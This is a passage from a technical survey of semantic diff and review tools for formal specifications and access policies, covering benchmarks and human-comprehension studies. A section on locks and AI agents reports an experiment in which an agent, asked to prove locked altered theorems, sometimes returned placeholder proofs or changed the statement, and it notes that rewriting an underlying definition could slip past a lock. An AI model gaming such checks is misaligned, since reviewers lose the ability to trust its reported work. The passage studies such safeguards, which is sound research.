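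Margrave lets users add constraints about the organisation, for example that nobody is both a student and a member of faculty. It marks every request that breaks one as "excluded by a constraint", a separate decision recording that the case can't arise. These constraints serve much the same purpose as a world model. Margrave compares the policies with their constraints applied, so when an edit adds an assumption that a forbidden request can't arise, as Edit 5 does, that request's decision changes from "deny" to "excluded by a constraint".

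Fisler and colleagues also ran Margrave on the policy of a working conference-management program with 50 yes-or-no variables. Loading the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. The policy's decision diagram had only 1,268 nodes, though such diagrams can grow exponentially in the worst case. Amazon's Zelkova and Cedar tools have since brought solver-based policy analysis into everyday use.

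Margrave doesn't rank one kind of change above another. A new permission may leak data, but when an edit is meant to publish something, the worrying change is a new denial. For the same reason, Fisler and colleagues doubt the value of only reporting whether the new policy is stricter than the old one. Administrators often loosen a policy deliberately, so they already know it is looser and need to know which requests changed and how.

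### SpecDiff and process models

Specifications of several processes running at once are much harder to compare by eye, because a tiny edit can change how their steps interleave. *SpecDiff* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2010) presents a tool for debugging such specifications as they evolve. A longer paper, *Differencing Labeled Transition Systems* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2011), tests the tool on a stack, a shared list in which processes add and remove items at the same end.

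In the original version, a process checks the top of the stack and acts on the result in one uninterruptible step. An editor splits the check from the action, hoping to let more work happen in parallel. The change only replaces one kind of "if" with another, but the number of states the system can reach rises from 438 to 1,102. One process can now find the stack empty, pause while another process adds an item, and then wrongly report that there was nothing to remove.

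SpecDiff builds the full graph of states for each version and matches states that look alike, similar to how GumTree matches parts of syntax trees. It then merges the graphs and colours the parts that appear in only one version. Xing and colleagues used this display and some queries to identify four types of faulty interaction between the processes. An ordinary verification tool had given them one counterexample, which covered only one of the four types and didn't show what the correct version would have done.

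However, two graphs can differ even when the specifications behind them allow the same behaviour. Xing and colleagues also compared two graphs of the same specification, one made with a standard shortcut that skips redundant orderings of steps. SpecDiff reported 83 states that appeared in only one graph. It can also make incorrect matches and miss true ones. In the stack example, the researchers' own manual check found that 95% of the matches SpecDiff reported were correct, and that it had found 95% of the true ones. SpecDiff is therefore useful for exploring why behaviour changed, but unlike the check with the Fail state, it can't prove that two versions are equivalent.

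### From many witnesses to a few

Edit 4 has infinitely many witnesses, since any distance from 1 m up to 2 m is one. Even when the number is finite, most witnesses repeat a difference that another already shows. *Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) describes a way to sort witnesses into groups and show one from each.

One example is a workflow for reserving up to 15 tickets. Two versions of it differ whenever someone orders between 0 and 11 tickets. Three of the steps can happen in any sequence, so each of these 12 possible orders has six sequences, for a total of 72 witnesses. If the tool groups witnesses that have the same steps in the same sequence, six remain. If it also ignores the sequence, only one remains.

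The tool can group witnesses without listing them all first. For diagrams of company records, it groups them by the types of thing they contain. When the solver finds a witness with managers and tasks but no other employees, the tool adds a condition that excludes this combination of types and runs the solver again. It stops when the solver finds no more witnesses, so finding three groups takes four runs.

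A summary loses information, but Maoz and colleagues can partly make up for this by showing a range beside each example, such as "fewer than 12 tickets". For edit 4, a reviewer would probably find "distance from 1 m up to 2 m, speed above 0.5 m/s" more useful than any single case.

How a tool groups witnesses also affects what the reviewer notices. Suppose an editor shrinks the slow zone around people from 2 m to 1 m and raises the speed limit inside it from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s. The robot may now pass someone at full speed from 1.5 m away, and may travel at 0.55 m/s when it is 30 cm away. Both cases break the old speed rule, so a tool that groups witnesses by the old rule they break would show only one of them, and the reviewer might miss the other change.

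### Counting what an edit allows

Two edits can both weaken a policy even though one adds a single permission and the other adds thousands. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) measure this difference with a tool called Quacky. It first uses a solver to find which of the four outcomes applies. It then uses a model counter, a program that counts the solutions to a formula without listing them, to find how many requests satisfy "new and not old".

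They apply it to a real mistake. In December 2021, Amazon widened a policy for the automated systems used by its customer support service, and accidentally included GetObject, the action that reads stored files. A bot published the change on GitHub, where several users raised concerns, and Amazon removed the action. For simplified versions of the policy, Quacky gives these counts:

| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
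|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| Edited, with GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected, without GetObject | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

GetObject accounts for about a fifth of the requests that the edited policy allows. Removing a less important action instead would have left the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ to the precision shown, so GetObject stands out in the count to some extent. Eiers and colleagues say that allowing GetObject raises permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but their figures show a rise of about 25%.

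These numbers probably would not have alerted a reviewer. The faulty version and the corrected one both show an increase of more than 66 orders of magnitude over the original. The totals are so large because Quacky counts every possible file name of up to 100 characters, and nearly all of those names belong to no real file. Users can restrict the count to files that exist, but a file of medical records would still count the same as a lunch menu.

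Counting works better when the editor knows what the count should be. In another example, a policy for a specific set of users admits 8.39 × 10¹⁰ possible user IDs because one entry contains a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any text. Without the wildcard, the policy admits exactly two, so an editor who meant to admit two people can see at once which version is right.

For the robot, someone would first have to round distances and speeds to make them countable, and the choice of rounding would affect the total. The count would also give equal weight to situations that arise every minute and situations that almost never happen.

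### Hard logics and bounded searches

Maoz and colleagues warn that computing witnesses can be slow and, for some languages, undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. The more a language can express, the more likely this becomes.

One option is to use a more limited language. Margrave, for example, covers only part of XACML, leaving out complex conditions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses first-order logic, the usual input language of solvers, so that a solver can check whether two formal versions of a requirement are equivalent. A solver can still run out of time on a hard formula. The tool should then report that the result is unknown and show the reviewer a tree-based diff, much as difftastic falls back to a line-based diff when it can't parse a file.

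Another approach, used by Ma'ayan and colleagues, is to compare the two versions one condition at a time, which takes only basic logical operations. A full comparison would be at least as hard as working out from scratch whether a controller exists. A condition that looks new may follow from several old ones taken together, so the quicker method sometimes reports a change where there is none and gives reviewers some unnecessary reading.

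Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, use some of the most expressive languages, and people may have to do part of the comparison themselves. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) examines a project that had drifted from its original outline while the proof assistant Isabelle continued to accept it. Of the 100 definitions and statements in the outline, 84 still had the same formal content. The researchers compared the other 16 by hand and recorded a reason for each judgement, but nobody checked those judgements independently.

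A tool can also make a hard search manageable by limiting the size of the witnesses it looks for. The diff for company records checks only cases with up to a chosen number of objects of each type, so it can miss differences that appear only in larger cases. *Dynamic Symbolic Execution for Semantic Difference Analysis of Component and Connector Architectures* (2025) describes two versions of a student voting system that behave identically until the input contains more than two items, so a search limited to two items would miss the difference.

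*The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, describes a later version of Margrave that can usually calculate the largest size it needs to search, which is three objects for one pair of conference policies. When it can't, it searches up to a limit that the user sets, or six by default. The policies may still differ beyond that limit, so a search that finds nothing is more accurately reported as "no difference found up to size 6", for example, than as "equivalent".

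### Accurate witnesses that explain little

A solver normally stops at the first solution it finds. For edit 4, it could return a distance of 1.9997 m and a speed of 0.5001 m/s. A reviewer might mistake this valid example for a rounding problem and not realise that the robot can now pass someone at full speed. Margrave shows its examples in no particular order, and Nelson and colleagues warn that some queries have enormous numbers of them.

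Maoz and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest witness in each group, which seems sensible for sequences and collections of objects, where a small example can be very clear. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, for example, a program has to find a place where a list of numbers goes down. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, a faulty formula accepts the answer that there is no such place, although the list drops from 6 to 0. For the robot, the smallest numbers aren't necessarily the most informative, so a tool might do better to pick a typical distance or the most dangerous speed.

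In *An Interim Summary on Semantic Model Differencing* (2014), Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe explain that they chose concrete examples over a single formula covering every difference because they believe engineers will understand examples more easily. They also want to spare readers from switching between kinds of diagram. A tool can highlight a workflow example on the workflow itself, but an example for company records needs a separate drawing. These ideas are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test them on readers.

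A witness also does not show which edit caused it. If a proposal changes ten definitions, the reviewer may learn that the robot can now speed past people but not which definition to correct. Maoz and colleagues propose grouping witnesses by the textual changes they involve, which would let a tool show each change beside its effects.

### Whether people wanted the change

A semantic diff can't show from two versions alone whether an edit was a mistake. In Maoz and colleagues' example of company records, engineers corrected a diagram so that managers also counted as employees. The diff returned an example in which a manager manages herself. This might be an error, or it might be how the company treats its chief executive.

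If the editor states what an edit should leave unchanged, a tool can check that too. Margrave lets users check a property of the change itself, for example that it didn't affect external grades, and the university can do this without a complete set of rules for its grading system. For edit 4, the editor could declare that nothing should change within 1 m of a person. The solver would confirm this, because every witness has a distance of at least 1 m. The reviewer could then focus on whether full speed is acceptable between 1 m and 2 m.

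*Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses a related idea, conditional equivalence, for programs. Someone states a property that correct behaviour has. The new program must give the same results as the old one wherever the old one had that property, but may differ elsewhere. A bug fix can therefore pass the check if it changes only the faulty behaviour. But if the property is too narrow, the check will allow changes to behaviour that people wanted to keep.

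When the requirement is written in ordinary language, an AI model can compare it with the formal text. In *claimcheck* (2026), one model translates a formal statement back into prose and a second judges whether the prose expresses the original requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation showed that the formal statement specified removing the last. A program that removed the wrong element would have passed verification. This check can catch a mismatch that a semantic diff cannot detect, but its verdict is an AI model's judgement, whereas anyone can confirm a semantic diff's witness by testing it against both versions.

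## Benchmark tests of diff tools on code and formal statements

In a benchmark test, researchers run a diff tool on a fixed set of changes and compare its output with answers they worked out separately. Such a test can't show whether people who use the tool catch more bad edits or finish reviewing sooner, and none of the researchers cited in this section measured either.

### Matching old code with new code

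Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark from 988 commits to open-source Java projects. Of these, 800 fix bugs, usually by changing a few lines in one function. The other 188 contain refactorings, and on average the share of lines they change is about eight times as large.

The two researchers ran six tools on every commit to establish the correct matches. Three were versions of GumTree: the 2.1 release, and the 3.0 release with either its original "greedy" search or the faster "simple" one. The others were IJM, which adapts GumTree to Java, MTDiff, which looks for additional moves, and the researchers' own extension of RefactoringMiner. One of the two inspected all the output. If a tool had matched everything correctly, they used its diff as the answer. Otherwise they combined the correct parts of several diffs and added any matches that all the tools had missed.

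The two researchers judged matches by criteria such as consistent renaming, preserved statement order, visual appeal and agreement with the programmer's own description of the commit. About 3% of the cases were debatable. They settled most of these by discussion and the rest by a vote in their research group. The process took six person-months.

The table gives each tool's precision (the percentage of its matches that are correct) and recall (the percentage of the correct matches that it finds) for whole statements and declarations. The scores leave out unchanged functions, which every tool matches perfectly.

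| Tool | Bug fixes: precision | Bug fixes: recall | Refactorings: precision | Refactorings: recall | Refactoring commits with a perfect diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 82.4% |
| GumTree 3.0, greedy | 99.2 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 74.1 | 14.9% |
| GumTree 3.0, simple | 99.1 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 73.9 | 13.8% |
| GumTree 2.1 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 90.2 | 70.9 | 11.2% |
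| IJM | 99.0 | 98.6 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 13.8% |
| MTDiff | 98.4 | 98.2 | 93.3 | 75.7 | 5.9% |

The tools score almost the same on bug fixes. On refactorings, every tool except RefactoringMiner misses about a quarter or more of the correct matches and produces few entirely correct diffs. Renamed variables cause particular trouble. In statements affected by a rename, greedy GumTree found only 41.5% of the correct matches, and only 21.4% when the researchers also counted the parts inside each statement. People who maintain a specification for years will also rename and reorganise things, so the refactoring scores are probably the better guide to how these tools would perform on specifications.

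RefactoringMiner's scores may be biased, as its developers acknowledge. They decided which matches were correct, and some of their criteria, such as consistent renaming, describe what they had designed the tool to do. But bias is unlikely to explain all of the other tools' errors, since many are plain mismatches. Greedy GumTree made 629 matches between items with incompatible roles, such as a variable and the name of a function, and MTDiff made 1,288.

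An earlier study, *A Differential Testing Approach for Evaluating Abstract Syntax Tree Mapping Algorithms* (2021), found similar problems without setting correct answers for each change. Fan, Xia and colleagues observe that a piece of code usually has only one best match, so if two tools match it differently, at least one is probably wrong. A program then picks out the worse match using rules such as how many words the paired statements share.

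In one example, a programmer changed a variable's type from HashMap to Map and added a similar line below it that also contained HashMap. GumTree matched the old HashMap with the one in the new line, so its diff shows the word moving there, although the programmer had replaced it with Map.

Fan and colleagues ran this check on 263,165 file revisions from ten Java projects. It found wrong matches by GumTree in 20–29% of the revisions, by IJM in 21–30% and by MTDiff in 25–36%. Twelve experts also judged the tools' matches for 200 statements on which the tools disagreed. The experts confirmed at least 98% of the errors the program reported, but it had found only 65–75% of the errors they identified. The program also can't detect a mistake that all three tools make, so the true error rates are probably higher.

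These figures are consistent with the newer benchmark, where the same tools produced imperfect diffs for roughly a quarter to a third of the bug fixes. A tool can therefore match nearly every statement correctly and still make at least one mistake in a large share of its diffs.

Line-based tools can recover some of this information without a parser. *BDiff* describes a tool that starts from Git's line-based diff and looks for moved or copied blocks of lines. For one change to Black, a Python code formatter, Git shows 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones. *BDiff* infers that the programmer moved a three-line block into one condition and copied it into another.

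On 2,997 changes to Python, Java and XML files, BDiff's edit scripts were on average at least 28% shorter than those of the other text-based tools. In quality ratings by ten people, BDiff scored higher than the text-based tools, tree-based tools and language models it was compared with. In a separate test with known edits, it identified 95.3% of the edits and got the whole script right in 82.4% of cases. Because BDiff is text-based, it could suit a new specification language that has no tree-based diff tool yet.

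### Testing whether behaviour changed

Even a perfect match between old and new code doesn't show whether the program still behaves the same way. Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *SemaDiff*, try to find out by running both versions. In their example from an Apache project, a programmer shortened a function called getTokenList. The function used to return a fresh copy of a list, but now returns a view of the program's internal data. The edit looks like tidying up, yet code that adds an item to the returned list now fails, and code that changes an item also changes the internal data.

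Existing tests often can't catch this sort of change. After a rename they may not compile, and some never run the changed code. SemaDiff therefore has an AI model write a small piece of code that calls the changed functions and works in both versions. The model then writes tests for this calling code and for any existing code that uses the changed functions. SemaDiff runs the same tests on both versions and reports a change in behaviour if any result differs. The generated calling code exposed 98% of the changes that SemaDiff found, compared with about 15% for the projects' own calling code.

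Three of the researchers labelled 183 refactoring commits from seven Java projects by hand according to whether they changed behaviour, and discussed 41 ambiguous ones together. SemaDiff, using GPT-5, flagged 53 of the 95 commits that changed behaviour and none of the 88 that didn't. Going by the reported rates, it wrongly judged that 37 of the remaining 42 preserved behaviour, and failed to run on the other five.

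Ayub and colleagues also had the same AI model judge each commit from the diff alone, without running any code. It caught 87 of the 95 behaviour changes and wrongly flagged 16 of the 88 harmless commits. They favour SemaDiff because its flags were always right, which suits someone collecting reliable examples of behaviour changes. A safety reviewer who wants to skip harmless edits needs a tool that misses few behaviour changes. A reviewer who skipped every commit SemaDiff did not flag would miss 37 behaviour changes, compared with 8 when relying on the AI model's judgement.

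SemaDiff has the advantage that each flag comes with a test anyone can run, which serves much the same purpose as a witness. A reviewer could use both methods and skip an edit only if neither raises a flag.

The labels may make SemaDiff look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers counted any new functionality as a change in behaviour, even just making a private function public. A test that must run on both versions can't call a function that is public in only one, so this rule probably explains some of SemaDiff's misses.

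### Keeping approvals attached to statements

Reviewers of a long-lived specification also need to know which of their earlier approvals still apply after an edit. Tracking the approved text is an unreliable way to find out. *CodeMapper* (2025) tests how well tools can take a passage in one version of a program and find it in another. On one set of changes, a line-based diff found exactly the right passage 43% of the time, a word-based diff 54%, and the CodeMapper tool 77%. Even when a tool finds the right passage, its meaning may have changed, because it also depends on definitions elsewhere.

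*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that attaches approvals to formal meaning. The tool works with Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof. Lean can accept a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. To show how often this happens, the paper cites a test in which an AI agent translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% were faithful to the original.

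Before the kernel checks a statement, Lean expands the notation and fills in everything the author left implicit. The result is called an elaborated term, and ProofPatch compares these terms instead of the source text. Two edits to Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, show why this helps:

- An editor rewrote some statements in a new, shorter notation. Their text changed, but their elaborated terms were the same as before by the kernel's own test of equality.
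- An editor added the word "scoped" to a line above a definition. The definition's text didn't change, but Lean now filled in a different procedure for deciding an if-then-else condition inside it. The statements of 26 theorems use this definition, and a line-based diff shows no change to any of them.

ProofPatch first removes details with no logical effect, such as local variable names, from each elaborated term. It then computes a fingerprint, a short code that in practice changes whenever the remaining term does. A theorem's fingerprint covers its statement but not its proof, since the kernel checks proofs. A definition's fingerprint also covers its body.

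The tool then combines fingerprints to cover a statement's dependency closure, meaning all the definitions it relies on, directly or through other definitions:

R(d) = H( F(d), the pairs (u, R(u)) for every u that d depends on )

Here F(d) is the fingerprint of the statement or definition d itself, and H is a function that condenses its input into a short code. Each R(u) covers everything u depends on, so a change anywhere in the closure changes R(d). Anything a theorem uses only in its proof doesn't count as a dependency.

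When a reviewer accepts or rejects a statement, ProofPatch stores the decision in a "receipt" along with both fingerprints, a code for the plain-language version of the statement, and a code for the Lean version, the libraries and any imported project files. It checks all of these after each edit. If any has changed, it sends the decision back to the reviewer with a reason.

Reviewers can also lock a statement, so that the tool blocks any edit that changes it. For definitions, they can lock the body too. But a lock covers only the item itself. If the warehouse robot's specification were written in Lean and an editor changed "near" from 2 m to 1 m, any approval of "safe" would go back to the reviewer, because "near" is in the dependency closure of "safe". A lock on "safe" wouldn't block the edit, because "safe" refers to "near" by name and that reference hasn't changed. To block it, the reviewers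 would have to lock "near" as well, or set the project to reject any edit that sends approvals back.

Similarly, if reviewers had approved a theorem that a controller is safe in a particular world model, they would have to review it again after someone added an assumption to the model's definition. This would catch edit 5 from the warehouse example.

### The "clamp" example

Che and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a function that forces a number x into the interval from lo to hi:

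```
clamp(lo, hi, x) = max(lo, min(hi, x))
score(x)         = clamp(0, 100, x)
```

An upper-bound theorem states that if lo ≤ hi, the result is never above hi. Alice, a reviewer, wants to know whether the condition is needed, so she has ProofPatch remove it and test the theorem without it. The original proof fails, and random testing finds a counterexample. With lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, the result is 1, which is above hi. The condition is needed, so Alice accepts the theorem.

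A lower-bound theorem, which states that the result is never below lo, has the same condition. Here the original proof works without it and the plain-language version doesn't mention it, so Alice rejects the theorem for including it. She also locks the body of "clamp" because so much depends on it.

Someone then rewrites the definition as min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two versions agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but with lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7 the result changes from 5 to 0. Every proof in the file still compiles, and a line-based diff shows one changed line.

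ProofPatch blocks the edit because of the lock. It also sends back six of the seven stored decisions, which concern five theorems. Two of those theorems are about "score" and don't mention "clamp". The seventh decision stands because its theorem doesn't depend on "clamp".

Che and colleagues write that all six decisions still hold, since the five theorems are still true. However, Alice's reasons for two of them no longer apply. With the new definition, the result can never be above hi, so the upper-bound theorem no longer needs its condition. The lower-bound theorem now needs it, because lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1 gives 0, which is below lo. A reviewer who only confirmed that the theorems were still true would miss this, but re-running Alice's tests would reveal it. ProofPatch stores the tests with her decisions for that purpose.

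They also tried other edits, each made separately to the original file:

| Edit | What ProofPatch reports | Decisions kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of min and max in "clamp" | Body changed | 1 of 7 | Blocked |
| Write the outer max as an if-then-else | Equivalent rewrite | 7 of 7 | Accepted |
| Rename the variables inside "clamp" | No change | 7 of 7 | Accepted |
| Rename a theorem | Renamed | 7 of 7 | Accepted |
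| Change "score(x) ≤ 100" to "score(x) ≤ 101" | Statement changed | 6 of 7 | Blocked |
| Replace a proof with a placeholder | Proof missing | 7 of 7 | Blocked |

For the edit from 100 to 101, ProofPatch reports that the statement changed but not that it became weaker. The reviewer has to work that out, or use a semantic diff.

### How many decisions go back

To test ProofPatch on real edits, Che and colleagues took 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files. Nobody had recorded review decisions for these files, so they created a synthetic one for each of the 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions. They counted a decision as needing another look if the theorem's elaborated statement, or anything in its dependency closure, had changed in a way that failed the kernel's equality test. There were 118 such decisions.

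| Method | Decisions sent back | Sent back needlessly | Missed, out of 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the text of each statement | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Also compare the text of everything the statement names | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| Also compare the surrounding commands | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Send back everything in a changed file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch without dependency closures | 62 | 0 | 56 |
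| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

A diff of the statements alone would be a poor guide for reviewers. It missed two thirds of the decisions that needed another look, and more than half of those it sent back for review were unaffected. The other text-based methods either missed many changes or sent back over a thousand decisions needlessly. Even with Lean's own record of which definitions depend on which, they either missed 38 changes or sent back 1,612 decisions to reduce the misses to one.

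ProofPatch's perfect score isn't an independent result, because the researchers defined a relevant change in the same way that the tool detects one. The benchmark is more useful for showing how poorly text comparison matches that definition and how little work ProofPatch would create. The tool sent back 118 decisions, which was 0.9% of the total and about one for every two edits, although just two edits accounted for 54 of those decisions. Each comparison took about 10 milliseconds after Lean had loaded both versions of a file, and loading them typically took 13.5 seconds the first time.

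An early version of the tool raised many false alarms. On two of the 40 smallest edits, which only removed an import, it sent back 88 decisions and reported 110 lock violations. The researchers adjusted what the tool ignores until both numbers fell to zero. Those 40 edits are among the 229 test edits, so the researchers developed the tool partly on its test material.

The test also leaves out what could be the largest burden on reviewers in practice. Each pair of versions differs in a single file, while the libraries and all other files stay the same. If someone updates Lean, a library or a project file that other files import, ProofPatch sends every decision in the affected files back for review, whether or not the decision depends on what changed. In a large world model, most files would probably import a few files of basic definitions, so editing one of those could send almost every approval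 in the project back for review.

### Why an equivalent rewrite still goes back

After the edit that added the word "scoped", the definition gave the same results, and the theorems that use it stated the same facts. ProofPatch still sent back 27 of the 118 decisions because the old and new definitions are provably equal but not definitionally equal.

Two terms are definitionally equal if the kernel can confirm that they are the same just by unfolding definitions and calculating. In Lean, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n because n + 0 = n is part of the definition of addition. The equation 0 + n = n is also true, but it has to be proved by induction.

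The narrower test has practical advantages. It needs no proof search, and ProofPatch limits the resources the kernel may use. If the kernel reaches the limit, the tool treats the edit as a change. Also, if two statements are definitionally equal, the kernel accepts a proof of one as a proof of the other.

Provable equivalence would also be far too lenient for theorems. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, since both are true. An editor could replace an important safety theorem with "1 = 1" and prove the two equivalent.

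Definitions don't have this problem. A proof that the old and new definitions of "near" cover exactly the same cases would be good evidence that the edit is cosmetic. A tool could let editors submit such a proof and then keep the existing approvals that depend on the definition.

ProofPatch would currently require reviewers to approve "safe" again after two of the three cosmetic edits to the warehouse specification. It would ignore the re-wrapped line. But swapping the two conditions joined by "and" gives a statement that is provably but not definitionally equivalent to the original, and renaming "near" changes every statement that refers to it by name. A semantic diff would let both edits through without another review, but in a language as expressive as Lean's, some harmless edits will always go back to the reviewer.

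### Automatic evidence about a statement

ProofPatch can automatically run the test that Alice used, removing a condition to see what happens. It can also look for counterexamples to a statement as written, and for conditions that contradict each other and so make a statement vacuous. Che and colleagues ran these checks on 1,527 Lean statements already labeled as faithful or unfaithful to their plain-language versions. Most were AI-written translations of textbook exercises.

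When the researchers counted only counterexamples and contradictory conditions, the checks flagged 47 statements, and 45 of those flags matched the labels. The other two statements are versions of the same exercise and are false when n = 0, so their labels may be wrong. When the researchers also counted unnecessary conditions, the checks flagged 85 statements, 75 of them correctly.

But the checks found only 5–8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, for example because "for every" and "there is" were in the wrong place. Such errors can be found only by comparing the statement with the plain-language version. Changing 2 m to 1 m in the warehouse specification would also pass these checks, since the new version is consistent. Passing them is therefore very weak evidence that a statement is right.

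Qwen3.5-122B, an AI model that compared each statement with its plain-language version, caught far more of the unfaithful statements (87%) and judged 84.5% of all statements correctly. It was much less reliable on graduate-level mathematics, where it flagged 78 of 143 statements and was right about only 40, though a stronger model might do better.

Adding the automatic evidence to the prompt didn't improve the model's accuracy. The evidence was more useful when the researchers let a counterexample or a contradiction override the model's verdict. This changed seven verdicts, five of which became correct according to the labels. The other two concerned the exercise that is false when n = 0.

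### Locks and AI agents

Che and colleagues also ran the same model 344 times as an agent that edits Lean files. In 144 runs, the agent had to fill in missing proofs. In the other 200, the researchers altered a theorem, usually making it false, locked it, and asked the agent to prove it. This gave the agent a reason to change the statement.

With the standard prompt, the agent declined in 78 of 100 runs. In 11 it proved an altered statement that happened to be true, and in 6 it returned a file that didn't compile. ProofPatch rejected the files from the remaining 5 runs. Four still had a placeholder instead of a proof, and in the other the agent had restored the condition that the researchers had removed. With a prompt that forbade giving up, rejections rose to 8 in 100 runs. ProofPatch didn't accept any file with a missing proof or a changed locked statement.

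This shows that the check worked, but only 13 files tested it, and at least four of those only lacked a proof. An agent could also leave a locked statement unchanged and rewrite a definition that the statement relies on. A lock on the statement would not prevent this, as happened when someone rewrote "clamp", so the safeguard would have to be either the stored decisions or a lock on the definition.

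### Choosing which definitions to read

ProofPatch assumes that somebody has already reviewed the statements. In a large project, finding everything that needs a first review can be difficult. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the definitions that can affect what a chosen theorem means. In the paper's example, an AI model translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the type of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers and rounds the division down, so the statement becomes "3/2 = 1", which has a valid proof.

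The tool starts at the chosen theorem and follows every dependency in its statement. It also follows the dependencies in the body of each definition it reaches, but ignores the proofs of theorems. It always keeps axioms, which the project assumes without proof. If everything on the resulting list is right, and Lean's standard library and Mathlib are too, then the chosen theorem means what people intended.

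Yanahama and Sannai tested this on selected theorems from six projects. For each one, they compared the number of items on the list with the number that the theorem depends on in any way, including through proofs.

| Project | Average reduction | One theorem, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | 213 → 2 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 → 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 227 → 14 |
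| PhysLib, a physics library | 69.0% | 196 → 94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | 25 → 16 |
| XMSS, a digital signature scheme | 27.3% | 33 → 22 |

The reduction is largest for material that is mostly proofs and smallest for material that is mostly definitions. A safety specification and its world model consist largely of definitions, so the results for the signature scheme and the physics library are probably a better guide than those for the prime number theorem. Someone checking the physics library theorem in the table would still have to read 94 items.

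The percentages may also overstate the work saved, because the starting count includes items that matter only to proofs, which a reviewer who trusts the kernel has no reason to read. The number of items left on the list is more informative, although their length may vary from a line to a page.

Lean Atlas works on one version of a project at a time. After an edit, a reviewer could compare the elaborated terms from both versions and read only the items on Lean Atlas's list that had changed. In the earlier example, this would have led the reviewer directly to the rewritten "clamp". Yanahama and Sannai use the number of items as a proxy for reviewing effort, but have not measured how long the reading takes. They list an experiment with mathematicians as future work.

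## Experiments on how well people read formal specifications

A good diff shortens what a reviewer has to read, but the reviewer still has to understand the formal text it shows. Several research groups have tested how well people understand formal specifications, mostly by asking them questions about short ones and marking their answers.

### A test with a game of capture the flag

Robotics researchers often justify using formal logic by saying that people can read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of languages with operators such as "always" and "eventually". None of the papers' researchers had tested the claim on anyone but themselves.

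Siu and his colleagues then tested it on 62 adults, recruited from a volunteer pool open to the general public and from formal methods research groups. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case paired a map with a specification in signal temporal logic, which deals with measured quantities and lets each operator have a time limit. The map showed the start of a simplified game of capture the flag. The blue team wins if it brings the flag home while avoiding the red players, who never move.

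Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

A safety reviewer most needs to get the third answer right. Suppose a specification requires only that blue reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 30. Many routes that satisfy it win, but others lose because it doesn't require blue to avoid the red players.

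Participants saw each specification as the raw formula, as a decision tree, or as English text with one condition per line and indentation to show which conditions belonged together. Everyone practised on each format with feedback, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Siu and colleagues detected no effect of the specification's format, length or depth of nesting. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but it didn't measurably improve their answers. The English version had no unfamiliar symbols, so they can't be the whole difficulty. People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28).

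### What guessing would score

Half the specifications were valid. The other half were invalid for one of the two reasons, in unequal proportions that Siu and colleagues don't state. If n is the share of cases that no plan can satisfy, someone who answers without reading the specifications can expect to score

½ × v + n × a + (½ − n) × b

where v, a and b are the proportions of "valid", "no plan" and "some plans lose" among their answers. No kind of case makes up more than half the total, so this can't exceed 50%.

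| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the three answers at random | 33% |
| Answer "valid" half the time and split the rest evenly | 37.5% |
| Answer "valid" 80% of the time and split the rest evenly | 45% |
| Always answer "valid" | 50% |

The participants' average score is higher than random guessing would get but lower than always answering "valid" would get. Someone who ignored the specifications and answered "valid" four times out of five would match that average, so it isn't good evidence that the typical participant learned much from reading them.

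Some participants clearly did better than that. If everyone had a 45% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.7 questions. It was actually 6.1, so people probably differed a good deal in skill.

The scoring was also stricter than a real review would be, because participants got no credit if they rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason. In a real review, that rejection would still have blocked the specification.

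### A leaning towards "valid"

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding one is enough to show that a specification permits a good outcome, but a safety reviewer has to rule out all the bad ones.

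On average, participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who knew formal methods were very confident in both cases, with no detectable difference. If reviewers of specifications are similar, asking them how sure they are would be a poor way to decide which edits need a second look.

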